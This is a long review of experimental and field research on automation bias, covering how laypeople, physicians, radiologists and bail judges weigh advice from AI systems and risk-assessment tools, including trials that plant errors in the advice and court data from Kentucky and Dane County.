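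The experiments also differed in when participants saw the advice. The workers who rated defendants saw the COMPAS score before answering, while participants in the bail experiment had already answered and could see their first answer on the screen, so following advice that differed from it meant contradicting themselves. Because the two experiments also differed in the form of the answer, comparing them cannot show how much the order mattered. Engel and Grgić-Hlača did drop the first guess for some participants, and the court's warnings still had no effect on bail, but this result provides little evidence of how strongly the advice itself influenced participants.

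Overconfidence may also explain why people often use advice too little. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own evidence. The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. A weak average response to advice therefore doesn't show that people are reviewing it carefully.

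Money changed how people used the advice only when it rewarded agreement. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid one group for correct predictions, and its members changed their answers about as often as people without a bonus. Two other groups, which earned money for agreeing with the program, changed their answers in about 14% and 16% of cases, roughly double the usual rate. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of paying for accuracy. Participants did care about the money, because penalties for one kind of mistake or the other changed their predictions even before they saw any advice. Beck and colleagues likewise found no benefit from offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. Accuracy bonuses have little effect when people are already trying to be right and cannot tell when the program is wrong.

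Feedback did not help much in these experiments either. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told a group of 20 what each defendant had gone on to do, and the group made almost the same predictions as people without feedback. Starting with mostly good or mostly bad advice made no difference. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, it did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Yet feedback had a large effect when Jones and colleagues used advisers who were always right or always wrong. The bail program was much harder to judge. Over 50 cases, an adviser who is right 68% of the time beats a person who is right 60% of the time by only four cases, which is hard to notice when both make so many errors.

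Expertise offers limited protection. The Greek teachers were judging the kind of work they mark for a living, and the 340 judges and the German lawyers who rolled dice were passing sentence. Among the teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between such groups are uncertain. Knowledge does help people find errors. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a slip such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. A specialist would presumably have caught more of the figures that broke the rule.

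### What mock cases leave out

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the effects of advice in the laboratory as modest. They also point out that mock cases leave out much of a judge's work. Participants read a few relevant facts in the same format every time, while a judge has police reports, statements from victims and a defendant in court, some of it useful and some distracting. The useful information gives judges a good reason to override the program, which mock reviewers lack because they mostly see facts the program has already used. The distracting information could make a simple score more attractive. Mock cases can't show which of these effects matters more.

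The experiments also don't reproduce a judge's caseload. Participants in the first bail experiment judged 50 defendants in a single session of about 25 minutes. A judge may use the same program for years and develop a habit of following or ignoring it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that judges hear only occasionally, and late, how a defendant behaved after release. Judges are also more likely to hear about people they released than people they detained, so they learn more about mistaken releases than mistaken detentions.

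Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople because judges would have differed in their local rules and their experience with such programs. Green and Chen argue that the results may still apply to judges, since judges show many of the same biases and earlier lay experiments matched how judges use risk scores in practice. A judge's concern for reputation is harder to reproduce in an experiment. The groups paid to agree with the program come closest, but they earned the same for agreeing with either prediction. A judge, like the loan officer, would mostly be blamed for one kind of mistake, which is releasing someone against the program's advice and having that person commit a crime. That pressure would make judges more likely to follow advice to detain and less likely to follow advice to release, and an experiment that pays equally for both could not produce this pattern.

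## Trials with clinicians who are given wrong advice

A medical case often contains evidence against a wrong recommendation, unlike a bail file. A blood test may contradict it, or the radiologist can look at the scan again. Researchers can therefore test whether clinicians notice bad advice. They plant errors in some of the AI's recommendations, choose at random which clinicians see them, and compare the groups' accuracy.

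A trial that compares wrong advice with no advice measures the harm that wrong advice does. If the comparison group gets sound advice instead, the gap also includes the help that the group with wrong advice missed. Suppose doctors solve 70% of cases alone, 80% with sound advice and 60% with wrong advice. A trial comparing wrong advice with sound advice would find a gap of 20 points, although doctors with wrong advice did only 10 points worse than doctors working alone.

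### Planted errors in six written cases

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They describe it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of a paper published in NEJM AI in 2026. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they intended the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

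In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, the physician Azra Bihorac (2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, difficulty swallowing and weakness that worsened through each day. A blood test had found antibodies that point to myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. It cited as evidence a test of the muscles' electrical activity that the physicians had never been given.

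Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Participating physicians earned points for their leading diagnosis, plausible alternatives, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps, as set out in an earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Those given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

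These averages understate the effect of a single error, because the second group also got sound advice on three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other cases. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of that loss came from being misled and how much from not getting sound advice. It also cannot show whether the training helped, since everyone had taken the course.

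### Bias or ordinary bad information?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors induced automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a mislabelled laboratory result will also make a worse diagnosis, but few people would say the doctor was biased towards trusting laboratories.

The myasthenia case fits either reading. The antibodies in the file supported the right diagnosis, so answering ALS fits the definition of automation bias. But the recommendation also included an invented test result, and a physician who took it as real had to weigh it against the antibodies.

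Changing the source of the advice is one way to separate the readings. If physicians do just as badly when a human consultant gives the same recommendation, with the same invented test, the effect has nothing to do with machines. Goulas and colleagues made this comparison with Greek teachers and found that the AI label accounted for only a small part of the error that teachers left uncorrected. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used a similar design in medicine. In that study, 372 Danish primary care physicians made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The researchers randomly presented the signal as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test, and kept its accuracy the same. Repeating the experiment with planted errors would test the objection directly.

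Changing the source of the advice would still not show whether physicians gave it too much weight, since they might also trust consultants too much. To test this, a trial would need a group working without advice and a record of how accurate each physician believed the AI to be. If nearly everyone working alone recognised myasthenia, but many of those who saw "ALS" did not, the advice would have led physicians to disregard evidence they could interpret. If most physicians also missed the diagnosis without advice, following an AI with a good reputation would have been reasonable and would have added few errors.

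Clinicians' own accounts suggest that they change their minds both because the AI points out something they missed and because they trust it over their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reread mammograms with AI output and gave reasons for any changes. Their reasons for changing a rating were split about equally among having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are weak evidence of how often each reason applies.

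The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for predicting whether a hospital's doctors will stop a wrong proposal. On either reading, wrong diagnoses got past doctors who had been trained to look for them, but the remedy depends on why. If an invented test misled the doctors, they need a way to trace the AI's claims to the patient's file. If they ignored a real antibody result, they need a reason to weigh it before they accept the AI's answer.

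### Experience and the ability to spot errors

In an earlier American experiment that did include an unaided baseline, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 states cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from that baseline. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the lost accuracy.

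Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

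| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers rejected about one in five of the right suggestions and corrected about one in five of the wrong ones. They may also have replaced a few wrong suggestions with other wrong ratings, but there is little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Very experienced readers rejected right suggestions slightly less often, yet corrected nearly half of the wrong ones. Their advantage came mostly from distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones more accurately (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms), not simply from being more suspicious of the AI.

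Readers saw a suggestion with every image, so the table doesn't show how they would have rated the same mammograms alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which falsely marked an aneurysm on some scans. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both with and without the AI. With so few readers, the experts' unchanged result could be due to chance. Experts may also find it easier to dismiss a mark on one blood vessel than a wrong rating for a whole breast.

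Wrong advice can also change what clinicians recommend even when they read the image correctly. In a 2026 simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents rated breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right rating, they changed the recommended management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong rating but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Like the loan officer, these residents may have feared blame. They may also have thought that the AI's risk estimate contained information that the rating left out.

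### Real errors and time pressure

Planted errors may be unlike the mistakes that AI systems make on their own. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. To measure its influence on the 28 experts, the researchers fitted this equation to 560 estimates of tumour cell percentage:

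$$\text{final estimate} = \text{constant} + 0.55 \times \text{first estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI's estimate}.$$

For a given first estimate, each extra 10 points in the AI's figure was associated with 4.4 extra points in the expert's final answer. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring. But an expert should give about half the weight to an equally accurate independent adviser, so a weight of 0.44 alone isn't evidence of bias.

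The equation probably also overstates the AI's influence. An expert who looks at the same image two weeks later will give a somewhat different answer anyway, and nobody in the experiment did the second round without AI. If the first estimate was far off, a fresh look will usually land closer to the truth, and therefore closer to a reasonably accurate AI, even if the expert ignores it. This could explain part of the AI's weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate. The weight of 0.30 when the AI was further from the truth is better evidence that it swayed people, because a fresh look alone gave them little reason to move towards its estimate.

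The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. When they had as much time as they wanted, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. By this measure, the AI led experts to overturn 38 correct judgments and 29 wrong ones. A hospital that acted only on the cutoff could therefore get slightly worse results with the AI, even though it brought most estimates closer to the truth.

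For half of the images, the experts had to answer within 10 seconds. The AI's weight was 0.48 under this time pressure and 0.41 without it. There were 19 harmful reversals in each condition, but those made under pressure ended up an average of 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 for the others. Some extra reliance on the AI was sensible, because the experts' own first estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, though Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could also lead them to ignore good advice. They also note that pathologists usually feel rushed because of the number of samples waiting, and that a countdown on each image may not have the same effect.

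### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in practice can learn that a system is wrong by seeing how their patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through an online survey platform. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect did not differ between the two groups.

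In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Participants treated 89% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients with the label and 51 for those without it. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates.

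In the second experiment, with 118 participants, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was zero. Participants still treated 78% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and rated the drug at 67.6 for them. For the other patients, the figures were 37% and 47.2.

A physician who began the first experiment trusting the AI would have seen little evidence that clearly contradicted its labels. A typical participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance alone would often make the two recovery rates differ by about 14 percentage points.

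Chance cannot explain why participants in the second experiment thought that a useless drug worked, and the AI's labels explain it only in part. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially when most patients recover. Some participants may also have misread the question and reported the share of treated patients who recovered, without subtracting the share who recovered without treatment. Of the treated patients, 70% recovered, and ratings for the high-sensitivity group were close to 70 in both experiments. The labels more clearly explain the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

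Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. Participants knew nothing else about the disease, nobody told them whether the system had been validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers still argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the effectiveness ratings. In two earlier experiments by the same group, anonymous internet users showed the same pattern with wrong labels that were not attributed to an AI, which also supports the objection to Qazi and colleagues' conclusion.

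### Harm from wrong advice and gain from correct advice

A hospital cannot choose to have only the correct advice. Whether the AI helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and on how much doctors gain when it is right. Let $g$ be the gain from sound advice compared with no advice, $D$ the gap between sound and wrong advice on a single case, and $e$ the share of cases with wrong advice. The average effect of providing the AI is then

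$$g - eD,$$

so the AI helps as long as $e$ is below $g/D$. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests a $D$ of about 28 points. Estimates of $g$ vary much more.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases with or without access to a language model. The median scores were 76% with the AI and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* stresses that, in the same trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access therefore missed most of the benefit the model could have given them.

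The gain was much larger in a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had trained in using AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with the AI scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

With a gain of 2 points, the AI would do more harm than good once more than about 7% of its recommendations were as misleading as the planted ones. With a gain of 27.5 points, it would help at almost any error rate, because physicians given a wrong recommendation would score about as well as they would have without AI. These figures are rough because the trials involved different physicians and both estimates of the gain come from unaltered advice, which already included the model's own mistakes.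 The scores may not be comparable either, since physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% in one Pakistani trial and 71.4% in the other.

The Pakistani physicians may have gained more because of their training, or because their low scores without AI left more room to improve. In both trials, physicians would probably have scored higher on average by following the model more often. A warning that makes doctors distrust all of the model's advice could therefore lead to fewer correct diagnoses overall. The average score also weights every case equally, while a hospital may care much more about a few dangerous errors than about many small improvements.

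### How the planted error rate limits the results

Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases that one group saw, and Dratsch and colleagues put them into 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. Researchers need high error rates because experts have little time, and an experiment with one error in a hundred cases would need thousands of readings. But these rates make the average losses a poor guide to the losses in practice. If a planted error lowers performance on a case by 28 points, errors in half of the cases lower the average by 14 points, while errors in one case out of twenty would lower it by only 1.4.

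A higher error rate may also raise or lower the loss per error. Physicians who catch one absurd recommendation among six may check the other five more carefully, while doctors who have seen a system get hundreds of cases right have less reason to check the next one. The trials would then underestimate how often errors get through in practice. On the other hand, participants had little chance to learn that the advice was so poor. An AI that is wrong half of the time deserves much less trust than one that is wrong in 5% of cases, so if physicians trusted both equally, their overtrust in the worse one was partly a result of the error rate the researchers chose.

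The choice of errors also matters. Qazi and colleagues wrote mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify, but an AI's own mistakes might be easier or harder to notice.

Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying its assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, and comparing the notes cannot show what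 the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

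## Bail and sentencing in court records and field trials

American courts have used risk tools for decades, and their records cover many thousands of decisions by judges who had worked with the tools for years. Unlike doctors diagnosing written cases in an experiment, these judges had something to lose, since a bail judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may lose the next election.

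### From a risk score to a recommendation

The version of Kentucky's pretrial tool that courts used from March 2011 was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for having no verified local address over the past year, and 1 for a prior felony conviction. Totals could run from 0 to 24. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

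To turn that prediction into a recommendation, someone has to decide what judges should do at each level of risk. Data alone can't settle this, because it depends on how many people a court is willing to jail needlessly to prevent one crime. In 2011 Kentucky's legislature set the threshold at 14 points and recommended release without money bail for everyone below it, which was about 90% of cases. Judges had been granting such release in only 32% of cases. A threshold of 4 points would have matched what they were already doing, according to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

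### Why detained defendants leave less evidence

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him.

Judges, like the loan officer, have a reason to be harsh, because everyone will know if a defendant they release disappears.

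The missing outcomes also make it hard for researchers to tell whether a tool improves decisions. They can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because a judge may have detained someone over a threat described in the police report but not reflected in the score.

### Adding recommendations to existing predictions in Kentucky

Kentucky judges decided bail by phone. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention whether the tool rated the risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money (Albright calls this "lenient bail"). High-risk defendants got no recommendation. The law did not change how the tool computed risk, and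 judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in who was arrested would not be mistaken for a change in how judges set bail.

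The simplest comparison is between defendants who got the new recommendation and those who didn't. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, while the rate for high-risk defendants hardly changed.

Albright then looked at defendants close to the line. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only the first got a recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation can't explain all of that gap, because judges also heard the word "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the line, and fewer of those defendants had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage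 points attributable to the recommendation.

The estimate needs another correction. The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been getting the prediction for the first time. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 points got lenient bail, so this effect is an increase of 30% to 40% for marginal cases.

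These estimates depend on fewer than three months of decisions from before the law, so they are less certain than the dataset's size suggests. A separate check supports them. For people charged with a misdemeanour who scored zero on the checklist, a judge would have learned nothing new from the words "low risk". Lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Blame, information or anchoring

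Albright argues that the Kentucky law influenced judges by changing how much blame they would bear for a mistake. A judge who releases a defendant on the legislature's recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant commits a crime. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them, the law should have changed almost nothing, because most judges already knew the risk level.

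Under the loan officer's threshold formula, a judge who considers a visible mistake four times as bad as a needless detention would release defendants with up to a 20% risk of misconduct. If following the recommendation makes a visible mistake half as bad for the judge, that limit rises to 33%.

Albright gives examples of blame mattering to judges and prosecutors. During New York's bail reform, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail didn't fit his risk assessment.

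But the Kentucky comparison can separate the blame explanation only from the information explanation. Anchoring could also explain the results, since a judge who hears "release without bail" before forming a view may be drawn towards that answer. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect the law, even though it only made recommendations. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for overriding. Lenient bail rose at every score from 0 to 13, which fits all of these explanations. A summary of the paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, says more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

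Elections provide a better test of the blame explanation. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame explains this timing better than anchoring does, because a recommendation should anchor a judge equally strongly whether or not an election is near. The judges may also have become harsher towards risky defendants for reasons unrelated to the tool, though that too would suggest they were worried about voters.

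The best evidence that uninformative recommendations sway judges comes from older sentencing guidelines, which also give judges a recommended range. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases in which officials had made arithmetic errors. Recommendations that were too high or too low because of these errors changed the sentences. The errors gave judges no information about the offenders, so learning about the offenders can't explain the change. But the judges presumably thought the figures were correct, so they could have been anchored by them or could have chosen to stay close to the official recommendation to be safe.

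### Racial gaps

Albright (2024), an earlier draft of the paper, found that the recommendations helped white defendants more, but the 2025 version doesn't analyse race. The rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rates differed by about 10 points, although all of these defendants had the same recommendation.

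Most of the racial gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded by 4.1 points less on average.

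Albright suggests that a recommendation offers judges less political protection in racially mixed places. This is possible, but more than half of Kentucky's counties have very few Black defendants, and the others may differ from them in many ways. The relationship between a county's racial makeup and how often its judges accept the recommendation is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural. Whatever the reason, a uniform recommendation produced unequal results because judges who saw mostly white defendants accepted it most often.

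### Small effects on incarceration

The Kentucky law looks less successful if the aim was to keep people out of jail. Megan Stevenson, the first researcher to study it, pointed out the gap between what such tools could achieve in theory and what they did in practice. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, even though the tools recommended less of it for a large share of defendants. Judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations.

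This doesn't contradict Albright's results, because bail decisions and time in jail are different outcomes. If a judge stops requiring money from people who would have paid it, bail becomes more lenient but the number of people in jail doesn't fall. An increase in lenient bail can therefore overstate how much a recommendation affected defendants.

In Virginia, a tool identified low-risk offenders whom judges could sentence to something other than prison. Stevenson and Doleac, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often overrode its recommendations. The defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would do so. Of the four, only race was associated with longer sentences, with Black defendants receiving the longer ones. The tool's influence weakened over time, whereas people who worry about automation bias usually expect reviewers to check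 a system less as they get used to it.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated that judges who followed every recommendation would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The estimate assumes that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended as often as released offenders with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning some of them, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

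In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, incarceration fell after courts adopted risk tools (pooled odds ratio 0.63). More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, mostly because comparing a court before and after a reform can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Frequent overrides could mean that judges are catching the tool's mistakes or ignoring good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to find out which, using 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each judge got a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges. The judges usually decided from this report before the hearing.

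They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Release rates still fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain, which shows that they paid attention to the tool. The risk score changes at the same point, so the recommendation may explain only part of the fall. In Kentucky, the comparable gap after the law was 12.7 points, and the recommendation accounted for at most half of it.

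Judges can override a tool because their values differ and they want to release more or fewer people. They can also override it because they think it ranked the defendants wrongly. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

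Answering this requires knowing how some detained defendants would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released approximates the rate for that whole group. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent.

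By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For nearly 70%, the overrides were no better than random choices. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Most of these judges gave the tool's ranking of defendants too little weight. They would have had less misconduct if they had followed the ranking while releasing just as many people, even though rejecting half of all recommendations to detain makes a reviewer look independent.

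The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which shows that a human reviewer can add something even when the tool is better than most reviewers. These judges differed from their colleagues in how they used information the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, in the same parts of the risk range and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

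The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to serious warnings in the file. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after someone else was arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

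A court couldn't easily identify the better judges even from the outcomes of their decisions, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The analysis assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. Its findings were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants.

### The randomized trial in Dane County

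The Kentucky and mid-Atlantic studies rely on natural experiments, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized the advice. Imai and colleagues, who first analysed it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), call it the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying.

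The researchers computed a recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in a randomly selected set. They could therefore see how often the judge would have agreed with a recommendation anyway. These percentages come from the case counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
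|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges' agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points when they had it, with a standard error of 2.0. They agreed with it in about 75% of those cases, but most of that agreement would have happened without the tool, so the 75% figure alone doesn't show that judges were deferring to it. Some decisions moved toward cash bail and others away from it, so the overall rate of cash bail stayed the same.

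To test whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, which never appears in the records. Randomization gets round this problem, because both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would misbehave on a signature bond. That unknown share cancels out when the groups are compared, which leaves

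$$\Delta(\text{mistakes}) = \Delta(\text{cash bail}) + 2 \times \Delta(\text{misconduct on signature bonds}),$$

where each term is a share of all cases. The factor of two reflects the fact that, at a fixed rate of cash bail, releasing one more person who misbehaves also means requiring cash from one more person who wouldn't have. The tool made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the tool alone would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, at least in predicting missed court dates and violent crimes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor record of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, because that study held the release rate constant and tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. A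 harsher rule produces more needless cash bail even if it ranks defendants well. The judge may have been right to reject many of the recommendations because the tool recommended cash bail at too low a level of risk.

The trial may understate the tool's influence because it randomized cases rather than judges. A judge who saw reports in some cases could learn what the tool tended to recommend and apply that to cases without a report. The analysis also used interim data from a single county.

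### Scores as justification

Agreement can also mean that a judge has used a score to support a decision already made. *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*, an article in The Verge, describes the sociologist Sino Esthappan's interviews with judges about risk scores. Judges could cite a score when it supported the choice they favoured. In those cases the score helped justify the decision but didn't change it. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but the Dane County figures show how often judges' decisions can match a recommendation they haven't seen.

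Selective use of scores also makes the legal safeguards hard to enforce. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not determine a sentence, that reports containing scores must carry warnings about the program's limits, and that judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. The sentencing judge had said that the result would have been the same without the scores.

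The judge may have been right that the score made no difference, but such assurances are weak evidence. Most of the German lawyers who rolled dice also said that the number was irrelevant, and it still changed their sentences. A judge influenced by a score can usually find other factors in the file that support the same sentence, so requiring judges to explain their sentences doesn't reveal whether the score influenced them. The required warnings did not change mock bail decisions in experiments.

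### How strongly recommendations influence judges

The Kentucky and Dane County effects are similar in size when both are measured in percentage points. Lenient bail rose by 4.6 to 6.2 points at the line in Kentucky, and agreement rose by 5.6 points in Dane County. The Kentucky rise amounts to a 30% to 40% increase because few defendants near the line had been getting lenient bail.

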